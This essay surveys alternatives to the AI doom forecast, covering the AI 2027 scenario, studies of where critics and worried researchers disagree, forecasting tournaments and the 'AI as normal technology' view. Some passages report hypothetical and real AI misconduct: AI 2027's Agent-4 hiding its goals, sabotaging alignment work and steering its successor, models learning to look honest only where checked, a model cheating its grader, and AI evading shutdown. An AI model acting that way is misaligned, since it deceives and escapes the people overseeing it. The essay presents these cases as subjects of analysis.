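# Alternatives to the AI Doom Scenario: What Critics Expect Instead, and Whether Their Accounts Hold Together

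## The doom scenario step by step, and what an alternative must supply

An AI doom scenario is a forecast in which advanced artificial intelligence (AI) kills humanity or permanently takes away its power to decide its own future. The idea is decades old but had a small audience for most of that time. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Experts disagree widely about the size of that risk. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reproduces estimates ranging from 0%, by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, to above 95%, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has studied the danger for longer than almost anyone. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, puts it at 10–25%,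 which includes deliberate misuse, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, puts it at 50%.

From here on, "critic" means someone who rejects the doom scenario as a likely outcome, or who rejects the priority others give it. Many critics still want governments to regulate AI. Rejecting the forecast settles little about the future, because companies are still building AI and the United States and China are still competing. What do critics expect to happen instead, and are their accounts coherent?

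### The reference case

Most arguments for doom are abstract, which makes them hard to dispute in detail. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), is a story with dates. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, Eli Lifland is a forecaster with a strong record, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it readable. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and an invented Chinese rival, DeepCent, from mid-2025 onwards. Stripped of its detail, the story has five links:

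1. AI automates AI research. OpenBrain builds its models above all to help its own researchers. By early 2026 the company improves its algorithms 50% faster than its staff could alone, and in March 2027 a model named Agent-3 outdoes the best human programmers.
2. Progress speeds up. Each model helps to build a better one, a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. Algorithms improve at 4 times the human rate in March 2027, 10 times in June and about 50 times in September. If nobody slows down, December brings superintelligence: AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.
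3. The systems are misaligned. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend. OpenBrain's methods fail at this, and by September 2027 its newest model, Agent-4, has other goals and hides them.
4. The race with China prevents a pause. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, that is, the numbers that make up the trained model. By autumn DeepCent is only two months behind, so stopping to investigate Agent-4 could hand China the lead.
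5. Humans lose control. Officials, generals and executives rely more and more on advice they cannot check, until they can no longer take back the decisions they have handed over.

The case for the first steps rests on trends. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had found that the length of coding task they could handle doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. *AI 2027* projects that if the trend keeps steepening, models will by March 2027 complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that would take a skilled person years. The scenario also allows for bottlenecks. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best programmers working at 30 times normal speed, but they speed up research only fourfold, because extra coding brings diminishing returns and other bottlenecks remain. By September the main limit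 is a shortage of computing power for experiments. To refute this part of the scenario, a critic therefore has to show that bottlenecks would slow research more than *AI 2027* assumes.

In the scenario, misalignment develops during training. OpenBrain writes a document of rules and goals and trains its models to follow it, but nobody can look inside a model to check whether it has adopted them. Agent-3 first learns to act as a helpful and honest assistant. Then it trains on long, hard tasks, where gathering information, acquiring resources and impressing people all help it score well. Training rewards these habits so often that the model comes to pursue them for their own sake. It rewards honesty only where someone can verify the answer, so elsewhere the model learns to look honest. Agent-4 goes through much more of this training and works against OpenBrain.

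In AI 2027, researchers find partial evidence that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work. When they add random noise to copies of it, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as though the noise had disrupted the sabotage. This is suggestive but proves nothing, and the scenario deliberately leaves its fictional executives with that uncertainty. It had some real evidence to build on, since OpenAI had reported a model that cheated its grading system during training and wrote in its working notes that it meant to. That is far short of Agent-4's behavior, though, and AI 2027 says there is no consensus on what goals advanced systems will acquire. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland gave the particular goals chosen for the scenario perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right, since any single guess about an AI's goals is probably wrong.

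### Two endings

In *AI 2027*, a whistleblower leaks the evidence to the *New York Times* in October 2027, and a committee of company leaders and government officials has to choose between racing on and slowing down. The scenario describes what happens after each choice.

If they race, Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4. Agent-5 becomes the favourite adviser of nearly everyone in Washington who has access to it. China, now three months behind and frightened by its own researchers' warnings, offers large concessions for a treaty to pause, but the President refuses because America is winning. During 2028 each side's AI persuades its military that the other side is building terrifying weapons, and new industrial zones fill with robots. In 2029 the two countries make peace and agree to replace their systems with a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, but the deal is really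 a bargain between their two misaligned AIs. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills humanity with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

In the scenario, the last plausible chance for humans to keep control comes in December 2027, two and a half years before anyone dies. The loss of control leads to the deaths. Lifland told AXRP that he considers the outcome overdetermined once everyone defers to misaligned systems, and that the bioweapon is just one way it could happen. Critics who dispute the bioweapon therefore haven't addressed the main argument.

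If the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, OpenBrain cuts the link through which copies of Agent-4 share memory and brings in dozens of outside experts. The experts question isolated copies, which contradict one another because they can no longer agree on a story, and OpenBrain shuts the model down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but it reasons in readable English, so people can see what it is planning. It speeds up research 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. Meanwhile, the President merges the trailing American companies into OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. By January 2028, the researchers have an aligned model.

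Then the race resumes. The President rejects a compromise with China, preferring to win, and superintelligence arrives in April. China's AI is misaligned and secretly sells out its government to the Americans. The resulting treaty averts war. In 2030 an AI-assisted coup brings elections to China, and a world government follows, branded as the United Nations but obviously controlled by the United States. Humanity survives and grows rich, but along the way ultimate authority over the AIs passes to a committee of between ten and twenty executives and officials.

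AI 2027 is presented as an attempt at accurate prediction, with neither ending meant as a recommendation. When it was published, the team thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their medians were later. Lifland's own median for an AI that could replace the best programmers was 2030, and in July 2025 they moved the model's median back by a year and a half. Their forecast up to the end of 2026 mostly extends existing trends. After that, they think AI could progress from research engineer to superhuman up to five times slower or faster than in the scenario. The theft, the vote and the names are illustrations, but Lifland says that on the large questions of misalignment and the role of governments, they wrote what they thought most likely.

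They wrote the race ending first because they found it more plausible. Lifland recalls that they tried for a while to write a slowdown ending that would still turn out well if alignment took longer than two or three months, but could not find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a post on the site of Yudkowsky's research group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), goes further and argues that only the race ending is realistic and that the slowdown depends on "wildly optimistic miracles". This may show that good futures are hard to achieve, but it may equally be a result of granting the first four links before looking for a way out. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Larsen, apparently the co-author of *AI 2027*, is promoting a different plan, in which the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown and development takes perhaps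 a decade instead of a year.

### Where a critic can cut the chain

The probability of the whole story is the product of its links, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones held:

P(doom by this route) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × … × P(5 given 1 to 4)

If, for illustration, each link has an 80% chance of holding, the whole chain has about a 33% chance. If any one link drops to 10%, the total falls to about 4%. A critic therefore needs to find only one weak link, and two critics may reject the same forecast while agreeing on nothing else. But this calculation covers only one route. Showing that progress will be slow would rule out the scenario in *AI 2027*, but not one in which people hand over control gradually, over decades.

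The forum post *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* sorts the objections into five families. "Fizzlers" reject the first or second link because they think superintelligence is impossible or very far away. "Why-skeptics" and "Solvabilists" both reject the third. Why-skeptics think a superintelligence would not want to take over, while Solvabilists think researchers will fix alignment in time and keep enough of a lead to use the fix, which also requires the fourth link to fail. "How-skeptics" reject the last link. They think intelligence does not give an AI the power to take over, humans will keep control of the hardware, or many competing AIs will keep one another within the law. "Anthropociders" accept the takeover and welcome it, so they are not critics in the sense used here.

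The post also cites a British poll in which 61% of respondents who put the risk from AI below 1% explained that civilisation would be destroyed before then. Strictly speaking, these respondents reject the doom scenario, but their explanation shows how little we can learn from a low estimate by itself.

Some critics do not fit neatly into these families. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a normal technology, meaning a powerful general-purpose one, like electricity, that people and institutions can control. Much of their case concerns diffusion, the spread of a technology from invention through products into everyday use. Others care mostly about protection, and argue over the offence-defence balance (whether a technology helps attackers more than defenders), nonproliferation (limiting who can build or obtain powerful AI) and resilience (limiting damage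 and speeding recovery through many separate defences). Some critics who reject the priority given to a sudden takeover still worry about accumulative risk, a catastrophe reached through many smaller harms that reinforce one another.

### Three doctrines, one of them very wide

Amadori and colleagues offer a simpler classification, based on experts' published statements. The dominance doctrine holds that whoever first builds superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all others. Under the extinction doctrine, superintelligence arrives just as soon, but humanity loses control of it. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much, perhaps nearly all, of the work people do, while states, markets and the human species survive.

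The dominance and extinction doctrines differ only on whether the builders of AI can keep control of it. *AI 2027* has an ending for each outcome. The race ending follows the extinction doctrine, and the slowdown ending, which leads to an American world order, almost matches the dominance doctrine. Replacement stops playing a part in the story during 2027, when change outpaces ordinary economics and diplomacy.

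The map comes from people with a position in the dispute. Alex Amadori and Andrea Miotti list their affiliation as ControlAI, which campaigns on the dangers of superintelligence, and Eva Behrens and Gabriel Alfour list theirs as Conjecture, an AI company. In their conclusion they urge governments to set up international coordination now, without waiting for experts to agree that superintelligence is close. They also describe people who see AI development as an ordinary technology race as "heedless or even dismissive" of the ambition to build superintelligence. Their position helps explain why the map distinguishes sharply between the alarming views but groups all the others together, though it doesn't make the sorting wrong.

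Amadori and colleagues' replacement group combines people with very different views. It includes LeCun, who thinks language models cannot reach human-level intelligence, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long said much the same. It also includes the investor Marc Andreessen, who expects AI to create work, and Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, who has written that the price of labour will fall toward zero. Amodei is included for his essay on a world of cured diseases, although Amadori and colleagues also quote him in support of the dominance doctrine and list his 10–25% estimate under extinction. They acknowledge that many experts hedge between the doctrines, and they call replacement the most mixed of the three.

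The deeper problem is that the category groups people by the outcome they expect, even when their reasons are incompatible. One person may think AI will stay limited, while another thinks it will become enormously capable but remain under its owners' control. These two should give different advice to a government worried about China and warn of different dangers. Even the boundary with extinction is less clear than it looks. Amadori and colleagues' replacement category includes the argument that citizens lose their political leverage once wealth no longer depends on their labour. Their extinction category includes the argument that people gradually lose influence as AI takes over society's functions, which is hard to separate from the first.

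### Five tests

Kokotajlo and colleagues invited readers to write rival scenarios and planned to give thousands in prizes for the best. Some writers have since responded with scenarios of their own. Five questions will serve as the test for each critic's account, whatever form it takes. The questions are not taken from any of the works above, and no critic has agreed to them.

1. How capable does AI become? A calm future with weak AI and a calm future with superintelligence need quite different defences.
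2. What leads to what? There has to be a causal chain, with steps that someone could deny.
3. What do rival states do, and why? If Washington and Beijing hold back, each must have a reason that survives its distrust of the other.
4. What goes wrong? Some harm follows from any technology this widely used, and an account that names none has probably not looked.
5. What observation would count against it?

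*AI 2027* does well on the first four requirements, whether or not one accepts its answers, but its record on the fifth is mixed. It dates its milestones, and it says that misalignment would be far easier to notice, and the outlook better, if the systems that first automate AI research still reason in mostly faithful English. But in the race ending, nothing looks wrong from 2028. The AI behaves impeccably, diseases disappear, and the people who had warned of disaster are mocked. A peaceful 2029 would fit that ending and the critics' forecasts equally well, so the observations that could distinguish them have to come earlier, while people can still tell what the systems are doing.

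## Which premises critics and doom forecasters disagree on

Two research groups have tried to find out where critics and doom forecasters disagree. One used language models to analyse eight years of podcast interviews. The other paid sceptical forecasters and worried AI researchers to debate for eight weeks. Both concluded that the two sides mostly agree about which outcomes would be bad, but disagree about how AI will develop and what that will lead to.

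### Where podcast guests contradict each other

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) based *Why They Disagree* on interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast, where many prominent optimists and pessimists about AI have appeared. The interviews usually last two or three hours, so guests have time to give reasons. The sample covers nearly 500 episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

Language models first summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects. DeepSeek and Claude then separately broke each summary into conclusions and supporting premises, and GPT-4.1 compared the two versions and produced the final one. Each premise got one of five labels: factual (how things are), forecast (how they will be), causal (what leads to what), evaluative (whether something is good or bad) or definitional (what a word means). The models also added premises that the guests' arguments needed but left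 unstated. About three-quarters of the conclusions needed at least one.

This produced 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one and discarded 40 pairs in which both came from the same guest, leaving 9,182. The models then judged whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions in each pair. They judged 82% of the pairs inconsistent, compared with 37% for arguments about jobs and 26% for arguments about AI companions.

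Koçak and colleagues then used the models to find premises that clashed. They counted 12,761 root divergences on existential risk, which are clashes that do not depend on any other. For example, if one guest expects AI to improve slowly and another expects a sudden jump, they will probably also disagree about whether engineers will have time to test safeguards. The disagreement about speed would be the root divergence, because settling it would also settle the one about safeguards.

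| Type of premise | Average share of all premises | Average share of root divergences |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | 5.5% | 4.0% |

Facts make up well over a third of the premises but only a fifth of the root disagreements. Forecasts are rare but account for a disproportionate share of the root disagreements. The two columns would match if guests were equally likely to disagree about any premise.

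The low figure for existential risk probably reflects real agreement on values, not a failure to detect conflicts that the guests left unspoken. The models supplied unspoken value judgements too, and in the debate about AI companions they traced 30% of root divergences to values, so the method can find such conflicts. The exception is four speakers among the optimists who take comfort in machines carrying life's legacy into space even if biological humans die out. They accept an outcome that doom forecasters dread, but they don't dispute the forecast by doing so.

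Two doctoral students checked only the extraction step of the method behind these percentages. They reviewed 200 of the extracted arguments, accepted 196 without reservation and found nothing invented, but they compared the arguments with summaries that the models had written. The percentages come from later steps, in which models also classified which premises clashed and which clashes were roots.

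The sample also depends on one host's choice of guests, and the method counts statements, so a guest who draws five conclusions about extinction counts five times as much as a guest who draws one. All 9,182 pairs come from fewer than 200 conclusions. The researchers allowed for this overlap when they calculated their margins of error, and still found a surplus of causal disagreements of 11.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 16.9. The general pattern is therefore fairly solid for this podcast, but the 82% does not mean that 82% of experts contradict one another.

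### LeCun against Yampolskiy

One pair contrasts Yann LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody will be able to control a superintelligence. They appeared in different episodes and were not answering each other. LeCun concluded that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent safety.

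LeCun argues that superintelligence will arrive gradually rather than as a single event. Engineers will first build systems about as smart as a cat, add guardrails, and work their way up. He compares this to the turbojet, which designers refined over decades without starting from a general theory of safe jet engines, and the better engines were also safer. He also argues that the urge to dominate is hardwired into social species, and that people have little incentive to build it into a machine. If some systems do go rogue, he expects other people to have good ones to use against them.

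Yampolskiy compares permanent control of AI to a perpetual motion machine. The controlling software would have to stay free of bugs for a century or more. Nobody has ever managed this with a complex program, and a mistake that caused extinction could not be corrected. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified, can approach certainty but never reach it. A system that rewrites itself could also store parts of its code where the proof doesn't cover them.

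The models found seven clashes between the two arguments, three of them roots:

1. Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up? (forecast)
2. Can well-behaved AI systems stop rogue ones, so that people recover from a failure? (causal)
3. Countermeasures have followed earlier technologies. Does that pattern hold for a risk that allows no second chance? (factual)

The other four clashes, including turbojets against perpetual motion, depend on the first. Koçak and colleagues see no conflict of values, since both men regard extinction as unacceptable. They describe the remaining disagreement as three questions that researchers could investigate.

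Gradual progress seems compatible with Yampolskiy's fears, since AI could improve slowly for thirty years and still end up rewriting itself. LeCun needs the stronger premise that the lessons engineers learn from weak systems will still apply once a system is cleverer than the people testing it. *AI 2027* denies this premise, because the models in its scenario learn to look honest wherever nobody can check.

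The two conclusions can also both be true, regardless of how the models classified them. Nobody can guarantee that a jet engine will never fail, yet airlines manage the risk well enough for people to fly. Someone could agree with Yampolskiy that no permanent guarantee exists and with LeCun that the danger is manageable, provided they thought the remaining risk was small. AI research cannot settle how small the risk must be when everyone could die, because that is partly a question of values. Neither man's extracted argument contains a premise about it.

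### The optimists' reasons do not add up to one future

The models also sorted the arguments by causal mechanism and found 38 on the optimistic side and 32 on the pessimistic side. These are among the commonest optimistic ones:

- There is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, because progress is narrow and gradual and general intelligence may need new breakthroughs (10 arguments from 10 speakers).
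- The danger is human misuse, since AI systems are tools without a will of their own (8 arguments from 8 speakers).
- AI lacks the drives that evolution gave to animals, so it has no motive to threaten anyone (6 arguments from 5 speakers).
- Advanced AI would protect humanity from other threats, such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens (6 arguments from 5 speakers).

Four speakers say that a truly intelligent system would weigh many goals rather than pursue one to disaster. Four others base their arguments on oversight and shutdown switches. LeCun's argument from gradual guardrails appears only twice, and only one speaker argues that bottlenecks would prevent an intelligence explosion.

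We can't simply add these reasons together, because the first is that superintelligence is nowhere in sight, while the fourth depends on its help. They also fail under different circumstances. Fast progress would damage the first argument but not the second or third. A system that resisted being switched off would count against the third, even if it were not especially clever.

The pessimists' arguments are more alike than the critics'. The most common is that a misaligned superintelligence pursues its own goals and pushes humans aside (14 arguments from 12 speakers). The next three most common all describe technology advancing too fast for the people who are supposed to control it.

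### What would change their minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, asked people who disagree about AI risk what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify the evidence that would bring them closer. A version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

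Of the 11 sceptics, nine were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range predictions, and two were domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them. The organisers picked people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between the groups doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

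At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. After eight weeks, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates and none had raised theirs, but three of the six attributed this to how governments and the public were reacting to AI, so the sceptics' arguments had very little effect.

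Part of the gap comes from the definition of catastrophe. It covered only extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. It excluded permanent AI rule over billions of living people, which is also a doom scenario. But the two groups still disagreed when asked a looser question, whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group put the probability at 32% and the sceptics put it at 1%.

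Misunderstanding does not explain the disagreement either, since by the end each side could summarise the other's case roughly as the other side would have put it. The sceptics had spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned group 31. The sceptics mainly argued that extinction needs many separate things to go wrong, each of them uncertain, and that killing everyone is hard. Some concerned participants replied that survival also needs many things to go right. Which argument seems more natural to someone depends on what they expect to happen if nobody does anything special.

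Participants and organisers came up with about 250 events that might settle the disagreement and turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely they would consider catastrophe if the event happened. The table gives the median answers for some of these events. The groups' starting estimates for catastrophe were 25% and 0.10%.

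| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: concerned / sceptics | Catastrophe estimate if it does: concerned / sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% |
| A panel agrees that a theoretical solution to alignment exists | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% |
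| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% |
| Two major powers declare war and fight for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.20% |
| The US economy grows by an average of 4% a year or more | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.10% |

Knowing the answer to the first question would narrow the disagreement most, but for a typical pair of opponents the gap would only shrink from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. Most of that narrowing comes from the concerned side, which would lower its estimates a little if evaluators such as METR found no such abilities by the end of 2030. If evaluators did find them, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic thought such a finding very unlikely.

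Some of this immobility is arithmetic. A consistent forecaster's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is:

P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe if it happens) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe if it does not)

Someone who starts at 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to any event that would raise their estimate to 1%. Anyone that confident has to expect not to change their mind, though they could still do so if the evidence came.

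The difference in the alignment row is harder to explain away. Both groups gave a theoretical solution a 5% chance, but finding one would almost remove the concerned group's worry and would not change the median sceptic's view. The groups also trusted different people. Apart from a question about economic growth up to 2070, each group would have learned most from whether people like themselves had changed their minds, meaning superforecasters for the sceptics and alignment researchers for the concerned group.

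Rosenberg and colleagues connect this to broader worldviews. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments about things nobody had yet seen. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, as humans were to large mammals on most continents.

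Koçak and colleagues cite this study as support for their own, and both find that moral conflict is not the main problem. But the podcast study has no separate category for disputes over what counts as good evidence, as its authors admit, although such disputes do occur in the podcasts. Marc Andreessen, for example, told Fridman that arguments for AI extinction make no testable predictions and so are not science. He was objecting to the whole way of arguing. Calling the two sides' questions researchable is optimistic if they don't agree on what would count as an answer.

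### The sceptics' calm is partly about dates

When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about longer periods, the groups' forecasts were much closer. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable, and the concerned group gave 40%.

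The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics pointed out that a long tail of tasks might still need people, or that AI would need physical as well as mental abilities before it could do severe harm. The question was an imperfect measure of disaster, though. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that it was unclear whether the date should cover a world in which people choose to defer to AI advisers that really do serve their interests.

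These sceptics expect very capable AI within the century, followed by a long period in which humans stay in charge, so they give little support to the view that AI is harmless or will remain weak. Several also thought their own risk estimates were alarming. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

### What the forecasting record can settle

Most of the questions from the 2023 project will not have answers until 2030. The best record so far comes from an earlier tournament, which the institute ran with 169 participants from June to October 2022. It later recruited the sceptics for the 2023 project from that tournament. The median AI expert in the tournament gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

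By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the 38 questions also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture, so the result reflects forecasting accuracy in general more than accuracy about AI.

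On AI progress alone, the superforecasters seem to have been less accurate than the domain experts. According to a machine-written summary on Longterm Wiki, a reference site, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that later happened, while the experts gave 24.6%. For example, Rosenberg and colleagues note that superforecasters expected an AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

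Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters by more. But the average covers only advances that happened, which favors anyone who gives high probabilities to everything. A fair comparison would also include predicted advances that failed to arrive. In addition, the tournament's experts were not the same people as the concerned group of 2023, who thought catastrophe was far more likely.

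Suppose that critics do tend to underestimate AI progress. What follows for catastrophe? If only powerful AI could cause one, the estimate splits into two factors:

P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(powerful AI by 2100) × P(catastrophe if it arrives)

The sceptics' median forecasts were 90% for powerful AI and 0.12% for catastrophe, which implies about a 0.13% chance of catastrophe if powerful AI arrives. The same calculation gives about 23% for the concerned group. These figures are rough because the medians may come from different people, but nearly all the disagreement is about how likely catastrophe is once powerful AI exists, which benchmark scores don't measure.

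The sceptics gave only a 2% chance that AI would be creating and deploying new AI software by itself before 2030. Even if this had happened, their median estimate of catastrophe would have risen only to 0.21%. They were relying on other premises, such as good safeguards and the difficulty of killing everyone.

Being wrong about speed could still matter a great deal to the critics' position. If AI displaces humans around 2050 rather than 2450, some of the harm they spread over a thousand years would move into this century, and society would have four fewer centuries to prepare. The critics also judged rapid extinction unlikely partly because they assumed that the world changes slowly, and that assumption has failed for anyone who used it to predict AI progress. This is a reason to trust the assumption less when forecasting extinction, though it doesn't suggest that killing everyone has become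 easier. The Forecasting Research Institute treats how much less to trust it as an open question.

The same limit applies to people who correctly predicted progress, because someone who expects rapid progress and safe AI scores the same on a maths forecast as someone who expects rapid progress and disaster. The record is the strongest evidence against critics who, like the ten podcast guests, base their case on there being no near-term path to superintelligence. It is much weaker evidence against critics who accept that the systems will keep improving but doubt that the rest of the economy can absorb them as quickly.

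## Slow adoption as the limit on AI's effects

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may keep improving quickly, but they doubt that hospitals, law firms and governments can change at the same speed. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they present this as the median outcome without giving probabilities. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published the essay two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared.

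The essay also argues that people can keep control of advanced AI. It treats this as largely separate from its argument about speed, and says a reader can accept either one without the other. If the essay is right about speed, governments and companies will have decades to notice what AI does badly and correct it, rather than the months they have in *AI 2027*.

### From a new method to reorganised work

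Narayanan and Kapoor adapted an older theory of how innovations spread. They also drew on Jeffrey Ding, who studies how the gap between inventing a technology and spreading it affects competition between states. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the path into four stages:

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
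| Invention: researchers develop a method | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same few ideas |
| Innovation: companies turn it into products | An AI code editor | Trials of how much the product helps its users | Products that can do a task often fail to do it reliably |
| Early adoption: people and firms start to use the products | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn |
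| Adaptation: organisations, laws and habits change to suit | Software tailored to each user | Economic statistics | Reorganisation and legal change are slow |

The later stages in the table also affect the earlier ones. Developers learn from how people use a product, so slow adoption holds back the next round of invention.

Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models, measure only the first stage. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary that Narayanan and Kapoor checked in draft, quotes their explanation that the exam mostly tests recall of memorised material, which is what language models do best, and leaves out practical skills that are hard to test. They see the same gap between self-contained coding problems and real software engineering. They argue that the easier a task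 is to score, the less it resembles professional work, so people who follow benchmarks keep overestimating AI's effects.

Turning a capable model into a reliable product usually takes experience from real-world use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed three hours of playing against itself to surpass every human at chess. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in more places and collect better data. But that loop has taken more than two decades, because developers can't let millions of cars crash to find the software's mistakes.

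Much of what an AI system would have to learn is also not on the internet. Companies guard trade secrets, and employees have tacit knowledge that nobody has written down, such as whom to ask and which rules people ignore in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a harder limit when AI moves from reproducing human knowledge to extending it. Finding out whether a drug or an economic policy works requires experimenting on people. They think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, allow many more such experiments to suit AI developers.

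Safety is their main explanation for delay in high-stakes work. A tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. But this example does not fully support the claim that safety slows adoption. Safety concerns slow a technology only if someone has the information and the authority to object. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, 170 hospitals and other providers had adopted the tool since 2017, and the US Food and Drug Administration did not have to review it first.

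Where safety matters less, people still take time to work a new tool into their day. The essay cites a study that found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125–0.875 percentage points. Dividing that gain by the share of hours gives about 25% for each hour of use, so the tools seem to have been useful even though people used them little.

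The same study found that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer, which reached 20% of adults within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a computer cost far more than access to a chatbot, and that the comparison doesn't account for how many hours people used each. They think AI may have spread more slowly than the computer when measured by hours of use.

### Electricity, and how far the comparison goes

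According to Inc42's *AI And Electricity*, commercial electric power arrived in 1882, and engineers had most of the basic technology by the early 1890s. Industry took another 30 to 40 years to widely adopt electricity, which still supplied only 5% of all power in 1900.

Much of the delay came from the layout of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove every machine through shafts and belts, so owners had to place machines where the shafts ran. Owners gained little by replacing the engine with an electric motor and keeping the shafts. They gained much more once each machine had its own motor and they could arrange the floor to suit the work. According to *Productivity's Technology Iceberg* in MIT Technology Review, businesses took 40 years to figure out this kind of redesign.

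An insurer that uses a chatbot to draft the same letters it always sent would be doing the equivalent of keeping the old shafts. Redesigning how it handles claims would be harder, because that changes jobs, contracts and liability for mistakes. In some fields the obstacle is a whole institution. American air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

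The comparison is weak in one respect, because electricity needed generators, wires and new machines, whereas AI runs on computers and networks that most offices already have. Anthropic (2025), in a report on how people use its models, gives this as one reason for AI's fast uptake. Having the equipment already in place removes a large part of the old delay. The rest is the time people need to reorganise, which may be much shorter than forty years.

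But Narayanan and Kapoor think that, in one respect, it is harder to speed up work with AI than it was with electricity. Earlier software has already sped up many of the steps that were easy to speed up, so the step that AI improves is rarely the bottleneck. In competitive fields, the gains can also cancel out. If both sides in a lawsuit can draft ten times as many motions, the judge has more to read and the case isn't resolved any sooner.

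They use radiology as an example of a job that AI was expected to replace but has not. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outdo them within five years. Narayanan's slides show projections that the profession will grow for decades, even though nobody seems to have identified an ability at which radiologists still beat AI. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than its list of tasks.

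### The restatement, and what self-improvement would change

By September 2025 the essay had become the best-known alternative to *AI 2027*, but its authors thought many readers had misunderstood it. Some had warmed to it because GPT-5, released that August, disappointed them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) called this strange, since their forecast never depended on AI progress stalling. They expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so they think neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change whether readers agree with them.

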